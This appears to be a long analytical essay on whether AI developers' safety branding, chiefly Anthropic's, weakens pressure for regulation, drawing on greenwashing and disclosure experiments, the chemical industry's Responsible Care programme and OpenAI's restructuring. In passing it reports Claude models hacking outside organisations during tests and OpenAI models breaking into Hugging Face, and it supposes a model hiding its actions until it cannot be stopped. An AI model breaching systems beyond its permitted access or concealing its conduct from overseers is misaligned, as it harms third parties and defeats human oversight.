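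By the end of November, Amodei was asking for more. According to Hot Air's summary of his principles, the government could use a defined administrative process to block training and internal use, as well as release, when the risk was unacceptable. This sounds broader than the October draft, but nobody can compare the two properly until there is legislative text.

CAIS also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken safety bills in California and New York. The California allegation has some support. In 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to amend SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, partly to stop the state from acting against developers before any harm occurred. After they amended it, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, which was more support than most of the industry gave. The governor later vetoed the bill.

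Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger law than the version of SB 53 that California passed. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry, but this does not show what Anthropic asked for in private.

The lobbying charge is therefore partly right. Anthropic asked Congress for rules that would bind it, including mandatory testing and reporting, so it was not simply fighting regulation. But where its draft differed from the FRONTIER Act on enforcement, the differences mostly favoured developers, and Anthropic presented them to legislators privately while the public knew it as the company that wanted tough rules.

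### Choices that cost Anthropic money

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He also published a list of nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that he thought hard to reconcile with its image. They included version 3, the draft bill, $500 billion in deals for computing power, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Another was a letter, which Anthropic later walked back, telling Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outside organisations were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals.

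Amodei replied at length. He accepted that some of the examples were mistakes, but argued that the things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost "far outweigh" Calvin's list. thezvi reproduces the reply, in which Amodei says that Anthropic:

- supported SB 53 and other state laws when regulation was politically unpopular;
- kept strict biological safeguards that block some legitimate research and give rivals a selling point;
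- had models of its powerful Mythos class in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards;
- called in June for the government to have the power to block model releases;
- took a public stance in February that could have seriously damaged the company, a reference to its clash with the Pentagon;
- backed controls on chip exports to China, against the wishes of partners it depends on;
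- refused to sell its services to companies under Chinese control.

He also cited the company's long public reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic gave up enough for some of these measures that they are good evidence it cares about safety. The biological safeguards are especially persuasive because biologists who use Claude run into them and can complain, so outsiders don't have to take Anthropic's word that the safeguards exist or annoy customers. Anthropic also seems to have given up a lot by delaying Mythos, since Amodei says the delay probably sacrificed a significant part of a lead of several months. But a company short of computing power would have had another reason to limit access, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

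Other decisions are less clear. Export controls and the ban on Chinese customers may have lost Anthropic sales and goodwill, but whether they make AI safer depends on disputed views about China. Amodei said critics could suggest ulterior motives for each decision. thezvi doubts any of them was a scheme, but thinks circumstances forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases.

According to thezvi's summary, Amodei regarded the computing deals and the use of AI in research as ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. He said Anthropic could have handled the letter and the draft bill better, and defended version 3 as necessary for flexibility. These views rest on his theory of a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that a careful company can succeed. He believes this works much better if Anthropic is at the frontier.

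The theory explains much of Anthropic's behaviour, but it can also be used to justify almost anything that keeps the company ahead, including more computing power, faster research and dropping a promise to stop. It would be easier to test if Amodei said what Anthropic would refuse to do even if refusing meant falling behind. The 2023 policy included such a commitment, but version 3 removed it.

Calvin and Amodei were also measuring different things. Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic keeps its promises, because few of the items were promises. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies cited their own voluntary pauses when they called for stricter rules on 30 November. Those pauses deserve credit, but the companies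 decide when to start and end them.

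## Does safety branding weaken pressure for regulation?

A law could take the decision to pause out of the companies' hands, but legislators rarely pass one without pressure. Some critics suspect that safety branding reduces that pressure. Their hypothesis is that when companies take voluntary safety measures, or advertise them, they reduce public demand for binding regulation, an effect researchers call "crowding out".

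Safety branding could crowd out support for regulation even while that support rises every year, if it would have risen faster without the branding. This makes the effect hard to see outside an experiment.

Safety branding could also weaken pressure from some groups and not others. Voters might worry less, officials might decide that a law was unnecessary, and the researchers and campaigners who usually criticise companies might do so less. Most of the experiments concern the public. The evidence about officials and critics comes largely from particular episodes, which are harder to interpret.

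### How voluntary action could reduce support for a law

Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, sets out why people might want fewer rules when companies already seem to be acting voluntarily. In this account, public demand for regulation rises with how much good people expect a further government rule to do, and falls with how much they expect further action to cost.

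As $L$ goes up, $P$ goes down, because less of the problem seems to be left for the government to solve. $M$ goes up, because companies seem to have taken the cheap measures already. The effect on demand is

$$\frac{dR}{dL} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial P}\frac{dP}{dL} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial M}\frac{dM}{dL}$$

Each term is the product of a positive and a negative number, so both terms are negative. Demand for regulation therefore falls as voluntary action appears to increase.

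$L$ is a perception, so a company can raise it either by doing more or by appearing to do more. Most people can't inspect a company's work themselves. Kolcava suggests that they rely on a rule of thumb instead, trusting a voluntary measure more if it also seems to suit the company's profits. If he is right, Anthropic's wish to have AI companies compete on safety should make its promises more believable, whether or not it keeps them.

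Voluntary action could also increase pressure for regulation, by alerting people to a problem they had not thought about or by showing that a rule would be practical. In two other studies, announcements that companies had changed their practices sometimes increased public support for laws requiring the same practices, though the effect depended on people's politics. Researchers therefore need to measure whether voluntary action raises or lowers support for regulation.

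### Experiments on voters

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes by companies dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

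That last result matters for AI because an industry-wide pledge removes some of the reason people see for a law, even if the pledge requires less than the most careful company was already doing. When only one developer has a careful reputation, people can still see a reason for a law, because its rivals remain unrestrained.

Kolcava then asked whether exposing weak voluntary measures restores demand for regulation. In late 2019 he surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults, matched to the voting population by age, gender, education and region. Half the design concerned supermarkets and disposable plastic, and the other half car importers and carbon emissions.

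Some respondents read a neutral text about a procedure in the Swiss parliament. Others read the companies' claims about their voluntary measures, such as retailers' promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes. A further group read the same claims followed by what looked like a magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing. In the supermarket version, the article said that paper packaging was no better for the environment than plastic and that claims to be green were often "a bold lie". Everyone then gave their views on seven-point scales.

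| Statement | Effect of the accusation, compared with the neutral text |
|---|---|
| The companies' voluntary measures substantially reduce the harm | Agreement fell by 0.68 points |
| Protecting the environment is not in the companies' economic interest | Agreement rose by 0.48 points |
| The law should make companies publish reports on what they are doing | No significant change |
| The law should drastically reduce use of the products | No significant change |

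The accusation lowered the companies' credibility by 0.68, about 41% of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for a short text. Yet people who had stopped believing in the voluntary measures did not, on average, want the government to step in. Their support for compulsory reports was 0.16 points higher than that of people who had read only the companies' claims, a difference significant only at the lenient 10% level.

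The results for some groups look more like crowding out than the averages do. Respondents on the left, and those who cared most about the environment, became less supportive of government action after reading the companies' claims. The accusation did not raise their support above that of people who had read the neutral text. Among respondents on the right, who started out less supportive of regulation, the accusation did seem to increase support. Kolcava could not assign people's politics at random, so these comparisons are suggestive at best.

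There are other reasons to be cautious about the null result. The Swiss already strongly supported rules on disposable plastic, which left little room for support to grow. Respondents read a single accusation once, whereas a real scandal can stay in the news for weeks. Before the experiment began, all of them read that extensive government measures could be costly to consumers.

Still, if a reporter proves that a developer has exaggerated its safety, readers may think less of the company without demanding a law. Kolcava concluded that petitions and organised campaigns were a more promising check on business than spontaneous shifts in public opinion.

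No published experiment seems to have tested crowding out with AI companies, so applying these results to Anthropic or OpenAI means extrapolating from packaging and cars. In the plastic version of the Swiss study, the accusation made people put more responsibility on consumers, which may have reduced their desire for government action. Shoppers can buy less packaging, whereas people worried about an AI system escaping human control can't protect themselves by switching chatbots. Exposure might therefore increase demand for regulation more in AI. But many people know less about AI than about plastic waste, so company claims may influence them more.

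### What the polls can show

In 2026 polling, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast, even though developers had spent years describing themselves as careful. This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, that safety branding has left most of the public unconcerned about AI.

The 64% figure for concern is weak evidence about crowding out, because nobody knows what it would have been without safety branding. If it would have been 75%, the branding reduced concern by 11 points but still left a large majority worried. If it would have been 50%, the branding increased concern by 14 points, which is plausible because companies' talk about safety often includes warnings of catastrophe.

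The question also asked about speed. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a licensing law, perhaps because they distrust the government, or support one without caring enough to vote on it. Comparing polls over time would help only a little. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and any change in opinion that year could reflect events like that rather than the companies' claims about themselves.

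### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Voluntary measures that crowd out regulation do less harm if they work about as well as the law they displace. One of the best-measured tests of whether they do comes from the American chemical industry.

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry as a whole fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association. In 1989 the association launched Responsible Care, a programme it hoped would improve companies' environmental and safety performance and, by doing so, their reputation. It made participation a condition of membership.

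The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes didn't set specific results for companies to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could have met it by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress, and the programme didn't require outside checks. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time researchers studied the programme, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

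In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared programme members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the federal government's Toxic Release Inventory, in which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

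The researchers weighted each chemical by its danger, because adding up pounds of emissions would have counted arsenic the same as isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol. They divided the pounds emitted by the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that required an emergency response. That threshold is one pound for arsenic, so 100 pounds of arsenic counted as 100. It is 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so 100 pounds of it counted as 0.02.

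To avoid blaming a factory for being large or for making an unusually dirty product, they also estimated the expected emissions for a factory of a given size in each industry and year. A factory's score was the difference between its actual emissions and that estimate. They averaged the scores of each company's factories, giving more weight to the bigger ones, and tracked how the company's score changed from year to year.

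Companies that joined tended to pollute more than others of their size and type, and after joining they improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but members do not seem to have led this decline. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at about their old pace.

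King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that members improved more slowly. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the programme's effect was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The firmer conclusion is that membership did not make companies improve faster.

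King and Lenox suggest a possible explanation that is relevant to safety branding. The programme may have helped non-members more than members, by turning outsiders' attention towards the companies that had not joined. If so, membership shielded companies from scrutiny. They also point out that the industry was protecting its shared reputation. Fishermen who agree to protect a fishery suffer directly if the fish run out, but a chemical company suffers from pollution mainly when the public blames it. A trade association can therefore help its members by improving public opinion without reducing pollution.

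Companies choose whether to join such a programme, however, so members may differ from non-members in ways that also affect pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, later tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They had found in earlier work that members did not cut pollution compared with similar non-members. Their results for accidents, in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), were more favourable to the programme. In that study they used regulatory pressure over pollution to predict which companies would join, assuming that this pressure would not itself change the number of accidents. The programme may have done better on accidents because companies have their own reasons to prevent explosions in their plants.

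The industry responded to the first study by saying that the programme had changed. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the programme had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outsiders would verify. King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, citing a federal government report, that his research with Lenox had helped improve the programme. He also argues that effective programmes depend on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the better ones often have third parties check compliance.

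The nuclear power industry had stronger oversight. Its own institute inspected plants, and the institute was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could order a plant to shut down. King and Lenox thought this threat might explain why self-regulation had worked better in that industry.

None of these studies tested whether Responsible Care delayed a law, so they are not evidence of crowding out. But they do give reason to worry about it if it happens, because an industry's voluntary programme can look thorough and still leave pollution about where it would have been otherwise.

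### Officials and the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. No court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

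Malhotra and colleagues found that support for strict rules fell most when nearly everyone in an industry joined a modest programme. Government officials in their experiments also became less keen on strict rules. AI developers' plan for audits is close to this case, and an official who wanted to avoid a fight with the industry could now say that auditors were already on the way.

The accord does not seem to have displaced binding proposals, at least by the end of November. The FRONTIER Act had been before the House since July, and in October critics were still judging Anthropic's leaked draft bill against it. That draft would itself have made testing and outside evaluation compulsory. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for stricter rules. A voluntary accord also cannot cancel a state law such as California's SB 53.

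Trump opposed binding rules before the accord. In mid-September, Axios reported, he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The accord can hardly have caused his opposition, though it may have given him something to offer in place of a law. It could have changed minds in Congress, but there is no good evidence either way. If a bill stalls in committee, the cause may be the accord, the president, or the fact that most bills stall.

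*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) uses an economic model to examine why companies regulate themselves. In the model, a company with no regulator to fear gives in to activists only if a boycott forces it to, and would be better off if self-regulation were impossible. When a regulator might act, the company regulates itself to pre-empt a law, and the activists keep up their boycott to make a law more likely. On this view, voluntary measures are partly a sign that companies take the threat of regulation seriously, and they give activists a reason to keep up the pressure.

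AI companies fit the model imperfectly, because some have asked for laws. Anthropic, for instance, supported SB 53, which a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would not have done. Anthropic's support also gave legislators an answer to the objection that safety rules would ruin the industry.

However, a company can add to the pressure to pass a law while reducing the pressure to pass a strong one. Anthropic's draft bill, for instance, was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on enforcement. If a company with a reputation for caution says such a bill is enough, a legislator with little time to study the subject may believe it. Many of the critics who pointed out the draft's weaknesses knew the subject very well.

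### Whether safety groups hold back their criticism

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the MisAnthropic Statement, worries about Anthropic's influence over such people. It claims that Anthropic's reputation, funding and ties to safety groups mute criticism of the company.

Each part of the claim describes a plausible mechanism. People who regard Anthropic as the most careful developer may fear that attacking it will help someone worse. Money could also discourage criticism without anyone making a threat. The stake in Anthropic that Dario Amodei has pledged to give away was worth about $16 billion at the offer price. If 1% of that went to AI safety groups, they would receive $160 million, and a group that hoped for some of it would have a reason to be polite about the company. Researchers who want access to Anthropic's models, or whose friends work there, may give the company the benefit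 of the doubt without noticing.

These mechanisms are plausible, but that is not evidence that anyone has stayed silent. There was a great deal of criticism in autumn 2026, much of it from people close to the field, including Nathan Calvin's list and the backlash against the draft bill. Chris Painter of METR had already criticised version 3 of the RSP in public. METR now has staff inside Anthropic's offices, and a useful test will be whether they remain as frank.

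A good test of whether ties to Anthropic soften criticism would compare what groups with and without those ties said about the same event, and whether they were equally hard on OpenAI when it did something similar. This would be better than counting critics, because a count misses people who keep quiet. The test should also cover the accusers, since a tie to a rival could make someone too harsh as easily as a tie to Anthropic could make them too kind. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, for example.

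Some people also hold back for reasons other than money. In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander argued for cooperating with developers, in response to readers who wondered why people who feared AI did not treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies.

He mainly argued that shaming AI companies would slow only those that cared about the dangers. At the time, he thought the leading companies, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were also the ones that took the dangers most seriously, so a campaign against AI companies would hand the lead to companies that cared less, such as Facebook. Using made-up dates, he asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook to do it in 2044, with China perhaps following in 2048. He conceded that a much longer delay might change the answer, since safety research could advance a long way in 30 years.

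He also thought that safety researchers had a lot to lose. The companies funded good work by their own safety teams and gave the researchers access to the newest models. Most future safety researchers would have to come from the wider field of AI, where people might turn hostile if the safety movement attacked their work. Friendly companies might also agree to temporary safety measures, help to draft regulation, or even slow down when the technology became dangerous.

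The argument about access is still persuasive, because outsiders could learn little about how frontier models behave before release if every developer shut them out. The argument about shame is less persuasive now. It depends on companies with a conscience continuing to act differently from the others, and Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause alone because its competitors might not pause. Critics who spare a company because it is better than its rivals need to notice when the difference shrinks, which is less likely if they have stopped looking for faults.

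Alexander's argument is also much weaker against regulation than against shaming. A law that bound every American developer would not single out the careful ones, and he was willing to consider such a law even if the big companies helped write it for their own benefit. His main worry was that it would not bind China. Someone who accepts everything he wrote about shaming could still campaign for the strictest law Congress might pass.

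## Is openly risky conduct easier for the public to oppose?

If a reputation for caution protects a company from criticism, a company that takes the same risks without claiming to be cautious ought to be easier to oppose. Critics would not have to compare old versions of its policies or argue about what words like "sufficiently" mean in them. Some people who worry about AI even partly welcome reckless releases, because a bad enough scare might get the public to act.

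Openness about taking risks could make a company easier to criticise but harder to stop. Critics can't accuse a company of breaking its promises if it never claimed to be careful, and a company that openly admits to taking risks may not care what people think of it.

### Three steps between conduct and consequences

Public opposition stops a company's risky conduct only if people see the conduct, judge it wrong, and get someone with power over the company to act. This could be a regulator, a court, a large customer or the company's own staff, as when OpenAI's employees forced the board to reverse its firing of Sam Altman in 2023.

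Let $S$ be the chance that people see the conduct, $J$ the chance that they judge it wrong once they have seen it, and $P$ the chance that someone with power stops it once people have judged it wrong. Then

$$\text{chance that the conduct is stopped} = S \times J \times P$$

Suppose one company describes its risky conduct in ambiguous, reassuring language, so people have only an even chance of noticing the risk and may well excuse it if they do. But the company cares about its reputation and has made promises, so critics have a fair chance of getting it to stop. A second company is open about its conduct and gets more blame, but critics are less able to make it stop.

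| Conduct | Seen ($S$) | Judged wrong ($J$) | Stopped by someone with power ($P$) | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Open | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Open, with even less power over the company | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

Openness nearly doubles the first number and doubles the second, but the overall chance rises only from 10% to 14%. The break-even point is a $P$ of about 0.14, so if $P$ falls to 0.1, the public is worse off than with the ambiguous company. Openness therefore helps only if it doesn't weaken the public's means of pressure too much.

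If $P$ had stayed at 0.5, the open company's conduct would have had a 36% chance of being stopped, so it matters why $P$ is lower. Openness may not lower it at all. A founder who controls most of the votes and has made few commitments can be blunt because hardly anyone can punish him for it. In that case, the public already had little power over him before he spoke openly, and making a company that is more vulnerable to public pressure speak just as plainly would be a clear gain.

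A company may also become more open by giving up commitments that critics could use against it. Anthropic did something like this when it dropped its promise to pause development even if its rivals did not. Its safety policy now describes more honestly what it would do in that situation, but outsiders have less to hold the company to.

### What openness makes easier

Critics have much less work to do when a developer states its plans plainly. The Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex was partly about the meaning of an ambiguous sentence. If OpenAI had announced beforehand that it would release the model without the disputed safeguards, people could have argued from the start about whether it should.

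Experimental evidence also suggests that people judge openness about bad conduct harshly. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) compared people who said "It is never okay to lie" with people who said "It is sometimes okay to lie". Both then told equivalent lies. The paper reports six studies with 3,545 participants in total, some using written scenarios and others economic games.

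Participants thought worse of the people who had said that lying was sometimes acceptable, even though those people had acted consistently with their words and the others had not. In the first five studies, the moral ratings of the two groups differed by 0.34 to 0.71 standard deviations, which is moderate to fairly large for this kind of research. Participants also rated the people who had said lying was sometimes acceptable lower than people who had said nothing about honesty.

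Very few participants themselves believed that lying is never acceptable, but they took the absolute statement as a sign that the speaker would be honest in future, even after watching the speaker lie. Huppert and colleagues compare this with the 2016 US presidential election, when Hillary Clinton defended telling different audiences different things and opponents called her a liar for it.

If people judge companies in the same way, a developer that says it will sometimes release models it can't show to be safe will get more blame than one that promises never to do so and does it anyway. This supports the larger $J$ for open conduct in the example. It also helps explain safety-washing, because the researchers found that speakers, including US government officials, expected to be penalized for admitting flexibility. An executive who expects the same has a reason to promise more than the company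 will do.

These studies provide only limited evidence about AI policy. Participants rated individuals who lied, and people can think poorly of someone's character without wanting a law against the conduct. In Kolcava's Swiss experiment, accusing companies of greenwashing damaged their credibility but did not noticeably increase support for regulation.

Another argument is that risky releases alert the public by frightening it. In *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a LessWrong post, the writer begins by looking forward to the next public AI scare. The main example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which behaved aggressively towards users soon after its release in 2023 and drew heavy press coverage. The writer thought the episode had made some sceptics take the dangers of AI more seriously.

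The post names two people who changed their minds. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubted that language models were really intelligent, had become more worried, particularly because OpenAI and Microsoft had released their products so quickly and pushed Google into rushing out its own. Russ Roberts, who hosts the podcast EconTalk, seemed largely persuaded by a guest who explained the risk of extinction. The writer admits to not having reviewed public reactions systematically, so the evidence is limited to these two cases, and other things may have influenced both men.

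In a larger precedent, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima did a great deal to turn people against nuclear power, though it has killed far fewer people than fossil fuels for the same amount of electricity. Scares are an unreliable way to produce sensible rules. Fear after an accident can lead to restrictions that don't match the danger, and some of the worst dangers of AI might give no small warning first. For example, a model could hide what it is doing until it can no longer be stopped, with no earlier public scare like the one over Bing Chat.

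A scare can also divide people. The LessWrong writer points out that as the evidence for human-caused climate change grew stronger, about half the American public became more sceptical of it, and warns that the same could happen with AI. Once people's opinions about AI signal which political side they are on, a frightening incident may only harden each side's existing views. A scare raises $S$ in the chain, but its effect on $J$ depends on who is interpreting it.

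### Exposure and shame

In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007), the political scientist Jonathan Fox questioned the assumption that transparency produces accountability. He argued that exposure works through shame, so people who feel no shame may have little to fear from it.

Fox called transparency "clear" if it reveals how an institution really behaves, and "opaque" if the institution publishes information that doesn't. Accountability is "soft" if the institution only has to answer questions, and "hard" if someone can also impose penalties or put things right. A company could be clearly transparent, publishing everything about its risky conduct, and still face no hard accountability. In the example, this is the company with a high $S$ and a $P$ close to zero.

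A company that claims high standards is easier to shame. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked, critics could quote the company's earlier position on state laws, and within days it promised to rewrite that part of the bill. A company that had always opposed regulation could have ignored them. Safety branding can give the public some power over a company even when it is exaggerated, provided that someone checks the company's claims.

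Admitting to bad conduct can also make people more or less angry, depending on how the speaker does it. Huppert and colleagues found that an admission made matters worse. But earlier experiments in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) found that one could remove the penalty for hypocrisy altogether.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the five online studies that made up the 2017 research. In the first, 619 people read about characters such as a runner whose team-mate used performance-enhancing drugs. Characters who condemned the bad behaviour made a better impression, but only when participants didn't know how the characters themselves behaved. In the second, condemning the behaviour improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that".

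In the third study, 451 participants rated people who did something mildly wrong, such as downloading music illegally, after condemning it, denying that they did it, or saying nothing. They used a sliding scale to rate qualities such as honesty and likeability. Hypocrites averaged 32, liars 36 and people who had kept quiet 45. The gap between hypocrites and liars is the least certain result. When the study was later repeated with 338 people, the averages were 35, 36 and 47, though that sample was too small to detect such a small gap reliably.

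The fourth study, which bears most directly on openness, included "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and never condemned anyone. In the fifth, participants did not judge hypocrites less harshly for admitting to something unrelated but equally serious. Jordan and colleagues concluded that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal about their own virtue, and that a confession helps only if it corrects that signal.

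The two sets of results are compatible because the speakers admitted different things. The honest hypocrite accepts the standard and admits to falling short of it, saying "this is wrong, and I sometimes do it". The flexible speaker in the 2023 studies says "this is sometimes fine", which rejects the standard as an absolute rule, so listeners expect the speaker to keep breaking it.

A developer that calls safety worries exaggerated and releases what it likes resembles the flexible speaker and can expect more blame. One that warns that AI could be catastrophic and says nobody should be racing to build it, but admits that it is racing too, resembles the honest hypocrite and may be forgiven. If forgiveness halves $J$ for the open company in the example, from 0.8 to 0.4, the chance of stopping its conduct falls from 14% to 7%, the same result as halving the public's power over it.

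The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are close to the second kind, although the company admits no wrongdoing and argues that building the technology is justified. People may also be less forgiving of a fault that could kill them than of one involving downloaded music. The experiments give a reason to doubt that every sort of candour makes a company easier to oppose, but they don't measure how forgiving people would be of a developer.

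### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change how the person making it behaves. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with advisers who disclosed that they stood to gain from bad advice.

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe the experiment. Some participants, called estimators, guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. Others, called advisers, had better information about the jar and suggested a value. There were three conditions:

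- advisers earned whatever their estimator earned, so both wanted an accurate guess;
- advisers earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and the estimator didn't know;
- advisers earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and a handwritten note told the estimator so.

Disclosure prompted the estimators to mark down the advice, but not by enough, because the advisers exaggerated more when their interests were in the open. If, to use invented figures, disclosure led an adviser to add another $4 to the suggested value and the estimator to take off another $2, the guess would be $2 higher than without disclosure. In the experiment, advisers earned more when their interests were disclosed, and estimators earned less.

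The researchers proposed two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount what they say. They may also feel that a warning gives them permission to exaggerate, since the other person now knows what to expect. The second reason is a form of the moral licensing that the Ekonomim columnist saw in AI executives' talk of catastrophe, but it has experimental support. In a later study, participants thought it less unethical to give deliberately misleading advice if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

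The evidence for strategic exaggeration is more mixed. Among advisers who changed their advice after disclosure, many made it more biased, but a smaller group held back because they thought obvious exaggeration would fail. In an experiment where people estimated the selling prices of houses in Pittsburgh, estimators again earned less when advisers disclosed a conflict of interest.

Disclosure can even make people more likely to follow advice they distrust. In another experiment, participants chose between two dice with different prizes. Die A was worth more than twice as much as die B on average, and about 92% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Some advisers would get a prize only if the participant chose die B. When these advisers recommended die B, 52% of participants who didn't know about the conflict of interest chose that die, compared with 81% of those whose adviser had disclosed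 it.

Participants who knew about the adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to take it, because refusing would have looked like accusing the adviser of dishonesty or being unwilling to help. This added pressure was much weaker when an outside source told participants about the conflict privately. It was also weaker when they chose out of the adviser's sight or had time to think.

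Some of this probably doesn't apply to AI companies. Most voters will never meet Dario Amodei or Sam Altman and won't be embarrassed to doubt them. But a legislator whom a chief executive visits, or a reporter who depends on access to a company, could feel that pressure. The danger of licensing applies more widely. A company that has told investors its products might be catastrophic may feel that it has done its duty and that anyone who buys the shares has accepted the risk.

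Laboratory results also differ. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that some experiments find benefits from disclosure, and that feedback, penalties and professional norms might reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure helps most in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Bias in safety claims is rarely so obvious, particularly if the people making the claims believe them.

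In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another experiment with coin jars and concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse even when advisers have reputations to protect. They also suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That suggestion is less useful for AI, because a client can eventually count the coins in a jar, but customers may never find out whether a developer took a serious risk that happened not to cause harm.

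Loewenstein and colleagues still think that people deserve accurate information. They note that when disclosing product risks helps, it is usually because companies change their behaviour rather than because consumers choose better. A company that would be ashamed to publish a fact may fix the problem instead. But this again depends on the company caring, or facing a penalty if it doesn't.

### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

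In December 2024 OpenAI openly proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business, which was one of its main safeguards. The business would become a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would work on charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science.

A coalition that included former employees, Nobel laureates and more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups opposed the plan. Elon Musk was already suing, and Meta took his side. In April 2025 a group of legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI staff sent the attorneys general of California and Delaware an open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025). The letter listed six safeguards, with a prediction of what would happen to each.

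| Safeguard in place at the time | Under OpenAI's proposal, according to the letter |
|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Would end |
| Leaders have a duty to the charitable purpose that attorneys general can enforce | Would end |
| Investors' profits are capped, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Reportedly would end |
| Most board members are independent | Unknown |
| Artificial general intelligence belongs to the nonprofit | Would end by default |
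| OpenAI will stop competing and help a careful rival that is close to building such a system first | Unknown |

The table also shows that OpenAI had been explicit about control but had said nothing publicly about several other safeguards. The letter asked the attorneys general to demand answers and to stop the restructuring.

OpenAI's opponents drew much of their material from the company's earlier claims. In May 2023 Altman had told Congress that the company's "unusual structure" kept it focused on its long-term mission, and had listed the safeguards. *Not for Private Gain* quoted him at length and asked why safeguards that had protected the mission in 2023 had become obstacles to it in 2024. Critics of a company that had been an ordinary business from the start would have had no such testimony to quote.

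On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. In *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, thezvi thinks the open letter was plausibly a major cause, and takes the reversal as evidence that public pressure can work "at least sometimes". He also allows that the board may have reconsidered once it saw how people were reacting.

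The retreat was only partial. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests, and would no longer cap investors' profits. SoftBank could take back $10 billion of its $30 billion investment if the restructuring failed, but its finance chief said that "nothing has really changed" from its point of view. A follow-up from the campaign concluded that five of the six safeguards were still at risk.

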